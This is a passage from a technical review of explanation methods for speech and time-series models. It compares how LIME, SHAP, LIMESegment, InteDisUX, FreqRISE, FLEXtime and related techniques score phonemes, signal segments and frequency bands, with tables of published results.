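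Wu and colleagues did not test SHAP in either paper. Gatto (2025), in *Explainable AI for Speech Data*, a master's thesis, applied leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP to the phonemes of "Turn up the bedroom heat". The leave-one-out scores show how much depends on the unit:

| Word and prediction | Whole word | Each phoneme alone | First two phonemes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heat", object: heat | 0.550 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.666 |
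| "up", action: increase | 0.545 | 0.175, 0.006 | 0.271 |
| "the", location: bedroom | 0.087 | −0.001, 0.738 | 0.626 |

No single phoneme of "heat" seems to matter, because the model can recognise the word from the rest. The rows for "up" and "the" are stranger. Each word has only two phonemes, so silencing both should be the same as silencing the word, yet the scores are very different. This is probably because the word times and phoneme times came from different programs, which placed the boundaries in slightly different positions. If the vowel of "the" ran on into "bedroom", its score of 0.738 would belong to "bedroom" instead. Gatto listened to the altered recordings and thought the vowel was in the right place, although the "b" after it was less accurate.

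The LIME and SHAP results were inconclusive. For the location, they gave the vowel scores of 0.401 and 0.200 respectively, each the second-highest after the first vowel of "bedroom". An alignment error of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters for a long word but can cover most of a short consonant. Alignment was worse in other languages, and in one Italian and one German recording the program assigned no phonemes to the end of the sentence.

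### Which features should an explanation use?

*Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing informative acoustic features is a key challenge in explaining speech models. An explanation can only be as informative as the features it scores, and speech offers many more features to choose from than text. The paper calls the two parts of this argument richness and granularity.

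Richness concerns which aspects of sound the features represent. Scores for slices of a waveform show when something important happened but not which frequencies were involved, so if the model uses a spectrogram, they leave out information it received. But scoring the model's whole input doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) applied SHAP to a recogniser called DeepSpeech, and Fucci and colleagues object that its scores for MFCCs are hard to connect with anything a person can hear. They prefer spectrograms, though they admit that these take expertise to read.

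Granularity is the size of the units being scored. Models process speech in much smaller pieces than words, so an explainer that starts with words may hide what the model does. Fucci and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the smallest units first, then grouping the scores into phonemes or words. This way, a user could choose the level of detail.

Gatto's results show a problem with this advice. The leave-one-out scores for the phonemes in "heat" add up to 0.000, although silencing the whole word lowers the probability by 0.550. LIME and SHAP, which silence several phonemes at once, give totals of about 0.20 and 0.14. Grouping scores afterwards can't recover an effect that appears only when the whole word is missing, so it is safer to test the larger unit as well.

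Newer methods for speech-to-text models do start with small units. SPES, which *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) uses as its reference method, masks regions of the spectrogram and makes a separate map for each token in the output. It measures the effect of a mask by how much the model's probabilities for the next token change:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P')=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$$

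*P*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* with the original recording and *P*′(*v*) is its probability with the masked one. The result is zero if masking doesn't change the probabilities.

A map like this combines every reason for choosing a word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) asks more specifically why a speech translation model chose the feminine form of a word over the masculine one, or the reverse. The method masks parts of the spectrogram and scores them by how masking them changes the relative probability of the two forms. Hiding the top-scoring 1% to 20% of the spectrogram reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of examples, which is good evidence that those parts influenced the choice.

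Even simple units can mislead if their names suggest more than the units capture. In *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*, Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025) apply LIME to eight frequency bands, each 1,000 hertz wide, and describe the upper ones as high-pitch sounds. But they note that the basic pitch of adult voices lies roughly between 90 and 255 hertz, so the basic pitch of both high and low voices falls in the lowest band. The scores can show which frequencies mattered, but not whether the model responded to a higher-pitched voice. The researchers did not test the explanations with users.

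### Turning scores into sentences

A written explanation spares users from having to read spectrograms. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, produce one in three steps:

1. LIME, integrated gradients and saliency maps mark the parts of a spectrogram that influenced a deepfake detector.
2. A model that can read images describes the marked times and frequencies in words.
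3. An audio-language model receives this description and the recording, along with three acoustic features that SHAP ranked highest, and writes the explanation.

They tested the results on recordings in which only part of the speech was fake. Twenty annotators rated 600 explanations, 30 each, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each of five recordings, an annotator read six versions of the explanation and chose a favourite. The last column below comes from a separate automatic test of how often the stated time range fell entirely within the fake part:

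| Evidence given to the language model | Correctness | Support in the audio | Specificity | Times chosen as favourite (out of 5) | Time range inside fake part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 3.15 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 4.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.45 | 0.70 | 48.2% |
| Saliency maps | 3.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.75 | 48.9% |
| LIME | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 0.65 | 81.1% |
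| All methods, one detector | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.55 | 1.05 | 49.2% |
| All methods, three detectors | 3.85 | 3.60 | 4.30 | 1.50 | 29.5% |

Attribution scores clearly helped the language model find the fake speech. People preferred the version that combined three detectors and rated it the most specific, but it gave the right time less often than any other version that used the scores. Readers may value detail whether or not it is accurate. LIME had the best result in the last column partly because it marked very narrow ranges, which fit inside the fake part more easily but can miss much of it.

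None of the ratings measured how faithful the explanations were to a detector. Li and colleagues told the annotators that every recording was fake and asked them to judge how well the text matched the audio. An explanation could therefore receive a high rating for describing a real flaw in the voice, even if the detector had ignored that flaw.

The design makes this likely. The instructions tell the language model to prioritize the audio and treat the scores only as supporting evidence. The three acoustic features don't describe the detectors, because SHAP calculated them for a separate small network. The language model also sometimes suggests how someone made the fake, for example with text-to-speech software, which no attribution score can show. Readers can't easily tell such additions from statements based on the scores when both appear in fluent prose.

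Some additions will be especially convincing. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) cites research in which people most often thought a recording was fake because of a fault in its prosody, meaning its rhythm, stress and intonation. The research also found that people and detectors recognise fakes differently. A sentence about unnatural rhythm would therefore sound right to many readers even if the detector had responded to the silence before the first word. The output format has a separate field for evidence from the scores, but a stricter version could also require each claim in the main text to either name the score behind it or be marked as the language model's own impression of the recording.

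## Time series: segments of a signal

Software can estimate where spoken words start and end, but a record of a heartbeat, a day's road traffic or a star's brightness has no words to use as segments. *TS-MULE* (2021), which adapts LIME to forecasting models, describes time series as hard to divide without knowledge of the field they come from. An analyst could instead score every point in time separately, but those scores are rarely useful.

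### Why single points make poor units

In an invented example, a model calls a heartbeat abnormal when the average of 20 consecutive points is below −0.5, and in one recording all 20 points are at −1. Replacing one point with 0 raises the average only to −0.95, so the model's answer stays the same. Leave-one-out would therefore score every point at zero, even though the answer depends only on these points. Changing the answer requires replacing at least ten of them together.

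Real signals cause the same trouble because neighbouring points carry nearly the same information. SHAP replaces many points at once and can detect their joint effect, but it then divides that effect into tiny shares that are easily lost in estimation error. One data set of star brightness has 4,767 points per star, so the user gets a long, noisy heatmap.

Changing points independently also produces unrealistic signals. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) warns that adding random noise, a common way to make LIME's copies, breaks the dependence of each value on earlier ones. The explanation may then change sharply from one moment to the next even if the model is stable. Most methods therefore use segments, which are runs of consecutive points that they keep or replace as a whole.

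### One heartbeat, explained with LIMESegment

Sivill and Flach (2022) adapted LIME to time series in *LIMESegment*. They had to decide where to cut a signal, how to replace a piece realistically, and which altered copies count as close to the original. A lecture at the University of Würzburg applies their method to a model that classifies the ECG of a single heartbeat as normal or as showing ischemia.

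The cutting step, NNSegment, slides a window of fixed length along the signal and compares the windows with one another. For two windows *A* and *B*, it calculates the correlation

$$\psi(A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)\operatorname{Var}(B)}}$$

which is 1 if they rise and fall together and near 0 if they are unrelated. Each window's nearest neighbour is the one it correlates with most. If that is the next window along, NNSegment joins the two. If adjacent windows have their nearest neighbours in different places, there may be a boundary between them. NNSegment then compares each window's average divided by its standard deviation with the same ratio on either side, and joins it to the more similar side, until it has the number of segments the user asked for. For the heartbeat, it finds three boundaries and so four segments.

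Neither measure depends on scale. A low bump and a tall peak of the same shape have a correlation of 1, so NNSegment may miss a gradual change in the height of repeating waves.

Next, LIMESegment makes copies of the heartbeat with some segments replaced. For the list (1, 1, 1, 0), it keeps the first three segments and replaces the last. To make the replacement, it calculates a spectrogram of the signal, looks for a frequency that is strong and steady throughout, and turns that frequency back into a signal. The idea is that this steady part is the background behind the informative events.

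LIMESegment then weights each copy by its distance from the original. Instead of comparing lists of ones and zeros, as LIME's code usually does, it compares the signals themselves, using dynamic time warping (DTW):

$$\operatorname{DTW}(x,x')^2=\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}(x_i-x'_j)^2$$

Here π is a way of matching the points of one signal to the points of the other without going backwards in time. The signals (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) contain the same pulse one step apart. Their point-by-point squared distance is 2, but DTW matches the two pulses to each other and gives a distance of 0.

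Finally, LIMESegment fits a linear surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks large coefficients slightly. In the heartbeat example, using invented numbers, suppose the model gives a 90% probability of ischemia whenever the last segment is present and 35% whenever the background replaces it. The last segment would score about +0.55 and the others about zero. A doctor would see one coloured stretch instead of a hundred coloured points.

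Four segments have only 16 combinations, and the background is always the same, so LIMESegment can produce only 16 different copies of this heartbeat. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, noticed that three segments give only eight copies, so a sample of 100 is mostly repeats. They consider this too little data for the regression, but eight copies are enough to fit three scores and a constant, which require only four suitable copies. The bigger limitation is that all eight depend on one guess about the background.

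That guess can be poor. *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection* (Richards, 2023), an undergraduate project, applied the method to smartwatch data. The background for heart rate was reasonable and resembled the heart rate of a person at rest. But the background for step counts included steps while people were asleep, and the background for energy level, normally a smooth measure, was jagged.

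Richards also measured robustness, the share of explanations that stay the same after adding slight noise to the signal. His version for several channels scored 0%, even though the noise was only about a millionth of the signal's variation. Tran and colleagues measured 0.78 out of 1 for the original method on single-channel heartbeat signals, so the 0% score may come from Richards's adaptation or its settings.

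### Equal windows or fitted boundaries?

The simplest form of WindowSHAP cuts the series into equal windows and calculates a Shapley value for each. This takes little computation, but a boundary can fall in the middle of a peak and split the credit for it between two windows. TS-MULE offers several ways to fit the boundaries to the data, for example by cutting where the signal stops resembling its other parts. In *TS MULE Presentation* (2021), Schlegel, Vo and colleagues compared six ways of cutting and found that the best one depended on the model.

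TimeSHAP suits models that take long histories as input, such as a customer's bank transactions. It works backwards from the latest event until everything older has little combined effect, then treats those older events as one unit. This saves a lot of computation when recent events matter most. However, if one old event raised the output and another lowered it by the same amount, their combined effect would be near zero and the explanation would show neither.

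Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of cutting methods in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. They calculated Shapley values for segments from eight methods, including NNSegment and equal windows, on five data sets and four classifiers. The data ranged from hand gestures and weightlifting to star brightness. They tested faithfulness by replacing points in order of their scores.

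In most cases, the cutting method made little or no difference, and equal windows did as well as or better than the rest. One reason is that the other methods often produced segments of nearly equal length. The main exception was a neural network on the star data, where three methods produced very uneven segments. These three did worse than the others when the test replaced points with random noise and better when it replaced them with an average value, so no cutting method was clearly best even there.

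Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method used to cut the signal. Their experiments support only part of this, because they compare cutting methods and report no test that varies the number of segments. Tran and colleagues provide a little evidence on the number. When their method started with more, smaller segments, its explanations of one data set became more faithful but usually less robust to noise.

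Equal windows are therefore a sensible default for computing scores, but these tests don't measure how easily people can understand the windows. Doctors know the ST segment by name and know what changes in it mean. A window that contains half of the ST segment and part of the next wave could do equally well in a removal test and still be hard to discuss.

Uneven segments also raise the question of how to compare a long segment with a short one. Suppose a segment of 50 points scores 0.30 and one of 5 points scores 0.20. If every point inherits its segment's score, the long segment ranks first, and its points add up to 50 × 0.30 = 15, far more than the effect they are supposed to explain. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide each score by the segment's length:

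$$\phi_{\text{point}}=\frac{\phi_{\text{segment}}}{|\text{segment}|}$$

Each point in the long segment now gets 0.006 and each point in the short one 0.04, so the short segment ranks first. Dividing by length improved the faithfulness results in most cases, especially for uneven segments. Some improvement is expected because the test removes a fixed number of points at a time, so methods score better when they put the most effect into the fewest points. Dividing by length may also help readers, who might otherwise overrate a long coloured segment, as Schuff and colleagues' participants did with longer words.

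### Four ways to fill a gap

Once an analyst has chosen the segments, the filler determines what "removed" means. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) lists average values, segments from other examples and artificially generated data among the fillers in use. Take the short series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and remove the middle three values:

| Filler | Altered series |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 |
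| Average of the series | 0, 2, 2, 2, 4 |
| Interpolation (a straight line across the gap) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| The same stretch of another example | 0, 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Filling the gap with zero or the average creates a jump at its edge, which may itself change the model's output. Interpolation avoids jumps, but because this segment rises steadily, it restores the original series exactly. The segment would then score zero even if the model relied entirely on that rise. Interpolation works better for a peak, which it flattens.

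Values from another example look natural inside the gap but may not fit at the edges, and the score depends on which example the explainer draws. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) tested this dependence by explaining one series from each of four data sets ten times, with a different set of fillers each time. KernelSHAP's scores changed most, WindowSHAP's were fairly stable, and TimeSHAP's stability varied between data sets. The evidence is rough because it covers only one series per data set, but it suggests that grouping points into windows can reduce the filler's influence on the scores as well as the amount of computation.

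The filler in the table is the average of one series, but Papadeas and colleagues used the average of all training examples at each moment. For aligned heartbeats, that average would look like a heartbeat. A segment's score then measures the effect of its difference from a typical segment, which is close to what a doctor would want to know. In their tests, this filler and plain zeros usually did about equally well. Where the difference was substantial, they judged the average better, although their two faithfulness measures sometimes disagreed. Using several random training examples as filler did slightly better than either but took much more computation.

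### Letting the model choose the segments

Unlike NNSegment and equal windows, the method in *InteDisUX* uses the model to cut the signal. Tran and colleagues start with many small, equal segments and score each by summing the integrated gradients of its points. They then try merging each pair of neighbours. A merge is acceptable if it doesn't make adjacent segments more alike or lower a faithfulness score. The method makes the acceptable merge that leaves adjacent segments most distinct, and repeats this until no acceptable merge is left. The number of segments can therefore differ between inputs.

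They compared the method with LIMESegment and two earlier versions of LIME for time series, both of which use equal segments. Neves and colleagues' version fills gaps with average values, and Guillemé and colleagues' takes fillers from other examples. These are the results for ECG200, a set of heartbeats, averaged over five kinds of neural network:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
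| Neves and colleagues | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Guillemé and colleagues | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| LIMESegment | 0.179 | 0.780 |
| InteDisUX | 0.666 | 0.622 |

InteDisUX was the most faithful on all 12 data sets and more robust than LIMESegment on eight of them. LIMESegment was more faithful than Neves and colleagues' method on ten of the 12, but not on the heartbeat data.

The faithfulness score measures how far the model's confidence in the true class falls when the researchers reverse the top segment in time. InteDisUX has an unfair advantage on this score because it uses the score to choose its merges, but Tran and colleagues' other experiments show that this can't fully explain its results. When they kept LIMESegment's segments and only replaced its scores with integrated gradients, faithfulness improved on 11 of the 12 data sets. When they also changed the segments, without using the faithfulness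 score, it improved further on only six. Replacing the scores thus helped faithfulness more than changing the segments, which agrees with Papadeas and colleagues' results. The new segments also made explanations more robust on 11 data sets.

Reversing a segment is also an unusual way to test it. Reversal keeps all the values and changes only their order, so if a model relies on the segment's average value, its output might not change at all. InteDisUX needs gradients, so unlike LIMESegment, it can't explain a decision forest or a model behind a commercial service.

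### Recurring shapes and their context

*ShapeX* (2025) trains a network to learn shapelets, short patterns that recur across the data and help to tell the classes apart, such as a particular kind of wave in an ECG. For a new series, it measures how well each shapelet matches at every moment and makes a segment wherever the match exceeds a threshold. It then replaces segments in different combinations to calculate their Shapley values. A user can compare each segment with the learned pattern, which makes it more meaningful than a range such as "points 40 to 55".

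The same shape can mean different things, however. A spike in heart rate is normal during exercise and may be a warning at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, extend the approach by adding a summary of the whole series, which adjusts how strongly each shape counts as a match:

$$A^{\text{ctx}}_{t,k}=w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1+\alpha c_t)$$

*A<sub>t,k</sub>* is the match between pattern *k* and the signal at time *t*. The weight *w<sub>k</sub>* depends on the whole series, so a spike can get more weight in a resting patient than in a running one. The term *c<sub>t</sub>* adjusts the match at each moment, and α controls how much. CoLaX makes segments where the adjusted match exceeds a threshold. It fills removed segments by interpolation and calculates Shapley values from the outputs of the model being explained.

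Zhang and colleagues tested whether the highest scores fell on points already marked as relevant. Precision is the share of highlighted points that are marked, and recall is the share of marked points that are highlighted. All three measures run from 0 to 1:

| Data and measure | ShapeX | CoLaX |
|---|---|---|
| Four artificial data sets, area under the precision–recall curve | 0.685 | 0.888 |
| ECG, area under the precision–recall curve | 0.723 | 0.741 |
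| ECG, average precision across thresholds | 0.840 | 0.765 |
| ECG, average recall across thresholds | 0.696 | 0.674 |

CoLaX's large gain on artificial data depends on letting each pattern's weight vary with context. With one fixed weight per pattern for all inputs, the average fell from 0.888 to 0.637. But some of these data sets were built so that the same shape could mean different things in different contexts, which is the situation CoLaX was designed for. On real heartbeats, CoLaX was slightly ahead on one measure and behind on the other two.

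Learned shapes can also miss parts of the signal that the model relies on. CoLaX removes only the segments it has proposed and gives every other point a score of zero. Its proposals come from a separate network that learns to classify the data. If the model being explained relied on a flat stretch at the end of the recording but the separate network didn't, CoLaX would never test that stretch. Equal windows cover the whole signal, so they are safer for finding unexpected cues.

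### When one class hardly reacts

García-Peguinho and colleagues found that audio classifiers recognise fillers as sounds in their own right. A model with only two classes has to assign the filler to one of them. Suppose an engine monitor classifies a flat signal as "no fault". Replacing segments with zeros will quickly change a prediction of "fault", but a prediction of "no fault" will stay the same whichever segments the explainer removes, so every segment of a healthy engine's signal would score about zero.

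Tran and colleagues found a case like this in a data set of pedestrian counts. The classifier put all of LIME's copies of one series in the same class as the original, and they report that every segment can get a score of zero when this happens.

The same effect can mislead researchers who compare explanation methods. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, examined a common faithfulness test, the degradation score:

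$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(q_i^{\text{least}}-q_i^{\text{most}}\bigr)$$

Here $q_i^{\text{least}}$ is the model's confidence after *i* steps of replacing the least important points first, and $q_i^{\text{most}}$ is its confidence after *i* steps of replacing the most important ones first. A good explanation gets a high score because confidence falls substantially only when the most important points are replaced first. Researchers usually report the average score over all inputs, which can hide large differences between classes.

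Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. For two classes, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c=\overline{\mathrm{DS}}-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\bigr|$$

If α is 1 and the classes are the same size, this is simply the score of the worse class. Because the researchers sampled equal numbers from each class, their published figures also reveal roughly how the better class did. The table shows one network with zero filler and scores from occlusion, which replaces parts of the input and records the change:

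| Data set | Average score | Class that reacted less | Class that reacted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| FordB (engine noise) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Wafer (chip manufacturing) | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Almost all of the success behind the good-looking averages comes from one class. The fillers that seemed to work best overall often had the largest gap between classes. The same explanation method could look useless on a benchmark made up mostly of examples from the less reactive class.

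This experiment can't show whether the explanations were worse for one class or the test only worked less well for that class. The same researchers studied this with artificial data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a rising line, in 150 points of noise and made it taller or longer in one class than in the other. Since they knew where the pattern was, they could check the explanations directly. In seven of eight data sets, explanations located the pattern better in the class where it was taller or longer, so the explanations themselves differed between classes. The removal test and the check against the known locations also often gave different results for which class had the better explanations.

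Some of these apparent failures may be faithful explanations. A network could learn to detect only the taller pulse and choose the other class whenever it doesn't find one. The shorter pulse would then barely affect the decision, so a low score for it would be correct. Similarly, a doctor might call a heartbeat normal because nothing is wrong with it, without being able to point to a part that makes it normal.

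Baer and colleagues recommend checking results class by class, using the penalty to flag methods or fillers that work for only one class. The penalty doesn't correct the explanations or identify the cause of the gap. They also tried constant fillers from −2 to 2. On the two engine data sets, 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, so zero, the usual choice, isn't always best. For a single prediction, an analyst can at least repeat the explanation with a very different filler. If segments that scored zero now matter, the first filler probably hid their effect.

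### Height, slope or shape?

Even a correct score for a well-chosen segment shows only which part of the signal affected the prediction and by how much. In the heartbeat example, a score of +0.55 would mean that the last segment raised the probability of ischemia. The model might have reacted to the segment's height, its slope or the shape of a wave, and a doctor would draw different conclusions from each. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024) criticise methods that report only which segments were important. They propose explanations built from simple events in the signal, such as a rise, a fall or a peak.

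Readers often look at the plot to infer which property of a segment mattered to the model. Tran and colleagues explain a model that uses road traffic to recognise days with a baseball game. The middle of the day got a strongly positive score on a game day and a negative one on an ordinary day. They take this to mean that the model relies on heavy traffic in one case and light traffic in the other. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the height of the plotted line, and the model could have responded to a sudden rise instead.

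An analyst can test such guesses by editing one property of the segment at a time, much as Pastor and colleagues changed the pitch or speed of a voice. For a segment with the values 1, 2, 3, some useful edits are:

| Edit | Result | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every value by 1 | 2, 3, 4 | Height | Slope and shape |
| Flatten to the average | 2, 2, 2 | Slope and shape | Average height |
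| Reverse | 3, 2, 1 | Direction of the slope | The values themselves |

If raising the segment changes the prediction and flattening it doesn't, the model probably relies on the segment's height. The edits can create jumps at the segment's edges, so the analyst should smooth the joins and check that smoothing alone doesn't change the prediction. Editing one segment also helps little with a rhythm that runs through the whole recording, because the rhythm remains intact everywhere else.

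## Time series: frequency bands

Segments can't isolate a rhythm that runs through a whole recording. Suppose a two-second signal contains two waves, one repeating 5 times a second (5 hertz, or Hz) and one repeating 40 times a second. The model's score is the energy of the 40 Hz wave, added up over the two seconds. If an analyst cuts the signal into ten equal segments, each one contains eight cycles of the fast wave and one of the slow wave. Each segment therefore gets about a tenth of the score, ignoring effects at the cuts. Those ten equal bars are faithful, but a reader can't tell from them which wave the model uses. Frequency bands make it obvious:

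| What the analyst removes | Share of the score left |
|---|---|
| Any one segment of 0.2 seconds | 90% |
| The band from 0 to 10 Hz | 100% |
| The band from 35 to 45 Hz | 0% |

Frequency bands fail when the important feature is a single sharp spike. The spike's energy spreads over nearly all frequencies, so each band would get a small share of the score, while one time segment would contain the whole spike.

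### Removing a band from a signal

A model trained on raw signals can't read a list of frequencies, so the explainer has to convert the signal and then convert it back:

1. A Fourier transform rewrites the signal as a sum of waves, with a strength and a phase for each frequency.
2. The explainer sets the waves in the removed bands to zero.
3. The inverse transform adds up the remaining waves to make a signal of the original length.
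4. The model processes this signal, and the explainer records the output.

In symbols, the altered signal is

$$\hat x=g^{-1}\bigl(g(x)\odot M\bigr)$$

where *g* is the transform, *M* is the list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies them frequency by frequency. The model needs no retraining. Zero is also a more natural filler here than in a waveform, because it means that a wave is absent. The altered signal may still be unlike anything in the training data.

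A Fourier transform of the whole signal doesn't show when a wave occurred. An analyst who also needs the timing can transform short windows one at a time and mask blocks of time and frequency, as SoundLIME does for music. Shorter windows give more precise times but less precise frequencies. A 0.2-second window can only separate frequencies about 5 Hz apart, while a two-second window can separate frequencies 0.5 Hz apart.

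### Random masks: FreqRISE

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, adapted RISE, a method for images, to frequencies. FreqRISE makes *N* random masks, runs the model on each altered signal and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output for the class *c*:

$$\hat R_c=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f_c(\hat x_n)\,M_n$$

A frequency's score is roughly the average output over the copies that keep it. If each wave in the two-wave signal is a unit that is kept half the time, the 40 Hz wave gets 1, because every copy that keeps it has the full output. The 5 Hz wave gets 0.5, because half the copies that keep it also keep the 40 Hz wave. The waves are ranked correctly, but the 5 Hz wave is irrelevant and should get zero. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for LIME avoids this problem by subtracting a typical average. Brüsch and colleagues instead set low scores to zero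 afterwards, but have no firm rule for choosing the threshold.

FreqRISE was first tested on artificial signals whose class depended on which of four frequencies were present. One network was trained on nearly clean signals and another on noisy ones. FreqRISE ranked the right frequencies at the top every time for both networks. LRP's score fell from 99% on the first network to 64% on the second, and the score for integrated gradients fell from 99% to 52%.

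They also explained two networks trained on the AudioMNIST recordings, one to recognise the spoken digit and one the speaker's gender. In the faithfulness test, they deleted between 5% and 50% of the input, starting with the highest scores, and summarised the probability of the true class as the area under its curve. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Digit: time | Digit: frequency | Digit: both | Gender: time | Gender: frequency | Gender: both |
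|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| RISE or FreqRISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

For digits, random masking worked much better with blocks of time and frequency than with time alone. This makes sense, since a spoken digit depends on which frequencies occur and in what order. For gender, frequency alone may be enough because the basic pitch of a voice lasts through the word, but the differences in the gender results are small. Comparisons between columns are also only approximate, because deleting 10% of the moments in a recording and deleting 10% of its frequencies remove different amounts of information.

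FreqRISE treats the model as a black box, but it needed 10,000 masks for each AudioMNIST recording.

### Learned bands: FLEXtime

Setting single frequencies to zero can add ripples to a signal. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a recording of a man saying "one". Zeroing every frequency outside 124 to 130 Hz produced ripples, mostly in the first third of a second. An ordinary filter, which fades out gradually at the edges of the band, did not.

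FLEXtime therefore splits the signal with a bank of *L* such filters and learns a weight *m<sub>l</sub>* between 0 and 1 for each band:

$$x^M=\sum_{l=1}^{L}m_l\,(h_l*x)$$

$$\min_M\;-f_c(x)\log f_c(x^M)+\lambda\max\Bigl(\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}m_l-r,\;0\Bigr)$$

Here *h<sub>l</sub>* \* *x* is the signal after it passes through filter *l*. The first term of the second formula is small if the model still gives class *c* a high probability. The other term penalises a mask only when its average weight exceeds *r*, usually 0.05 to 0.15. With ten bands and *r* = 0.1, the mask could keep the band with the 40 Hz wave without a penalty, but any additional weight would add one. FLEXtime finds the weights by gradient descent, so unlike FreqRISE it needs access to the model's gradients.

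To test faithfulness, Brüsch and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% of frequencies and measured the average probability of the true class. Higher is better this time:

| Task | Random frequencies | Integrated gradients | FreqRISE | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
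| Epileptic seizures | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.928 |
| Heartbeats | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Sleep stages | 0.289 | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.746 |

FLEXtime was the best or close to the best on every task, but it was clearly ahead only on digits. The seizure and heartbeat tasks are weak tests, since even random frequencies scored above 0.8. FLEXtime also had some advantage because the researchers chose its number of filters, filter length and *r* by their effect on this same measure, using separate recordings.

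The sleep-stage explanations are the easiest to compare with outside knowledge. The recordings are EEGs, which trace the brain's electrical activity. Averaged over many correct predictions, FLEXtime's weights for one stage of light sleep peaked near 13 Hz, where sleep spindles (short bursts at 12 to 14 Hz) occur. For deep sleep, or slow-wave sleep, they peaked near 2 Hz. For wakefulness, they didn't show the expected activity at 8 to 13 Hz. Brüsch and colleagues suggest the electrodes were poorly placed to record it.

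These peaks make the explanations plausible, but a test on a spoken "six" gives more direct evidence that they are faithful. FLEXtime marked high frequencies that the other methods largely missed, and the network still recognised the digit when the researchers gave it only those frequencies.

Making an explanation easier to read can lower its measured faithfulness. The filter bank for sleep had 256 bands, each only about 0.2 Hz wide. The researchers found the maps easier to read after adding a penalty for jumps between neighbouring bands, but faithfulness fell from 0.746 to 0.724.

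In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) extend learned masks to blocks of time and frequency. They tested their method, XACT, on artificial signals in which a telephone key's two tones were mixed with up to four irrelevant ones. On average, 97% of XACT's top two choices were correct, compared with 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for LRP. On sleep and speech recordings, no method was best on every measure.

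They also found a reason to distrust FreqRISE's high faithfulness scores. When they kept its top-ranked parts of the sleep recordings, the average probability of the true class soon reached 0.95, although the model classified only 80% of the complete recordings correctly. As with L-MAC, the test measures the same thing the method searches for, so a high score can mean that FreqRISE has found parts that strongly affect the model's output, even if the model relied on something else in the full recording.

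### Choosing a representation by sparsity

An analyst may not know in advance whether a model relies on a moment or a rhythm. Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, explain the same trained model in several forms and suggest choosing the one with the sparsest scores. Besides time, frequency and a combination of the two, they use the change from each value to the next ("difference") and a version of the signal shifted so that its lowest value is zero ("min-zero"). They define sparsity as

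$$\mathrm{Spr}=\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-E_i)}{n-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *E<sub>i</sub>* is the score of part *i* on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a constant above 1 that spreads out the results. In the two-wave example, the ten equal segments have a sparsity of 0. Ten bands of which only one has a score above zero have a sparsity of 1.

A sparse explanation can be wrong, so Rezaei and Liu also set every part with a non-negligible score to zero and count how often the prediction changes. These are the results for one network and occlusion, with the share of changed predictions followed by sparsity:

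| Data set | Time | Frequency | Time and frequency | Difference | Min-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 94%, 0.67 | 97%, 0.62 | 100%, 0.94 | 93%, 0.75 | 81%, 0.94 |
| Engine noise (FordA) | 57%, 0.24 | 85%, 0.88 | 96%, 0.91 | 52%, 0.34 | 52%, 0.87 |
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 95%, 0.28 | 75%, 0.50 | not tested | 100%, 0.75 | 100%, 0.45 |

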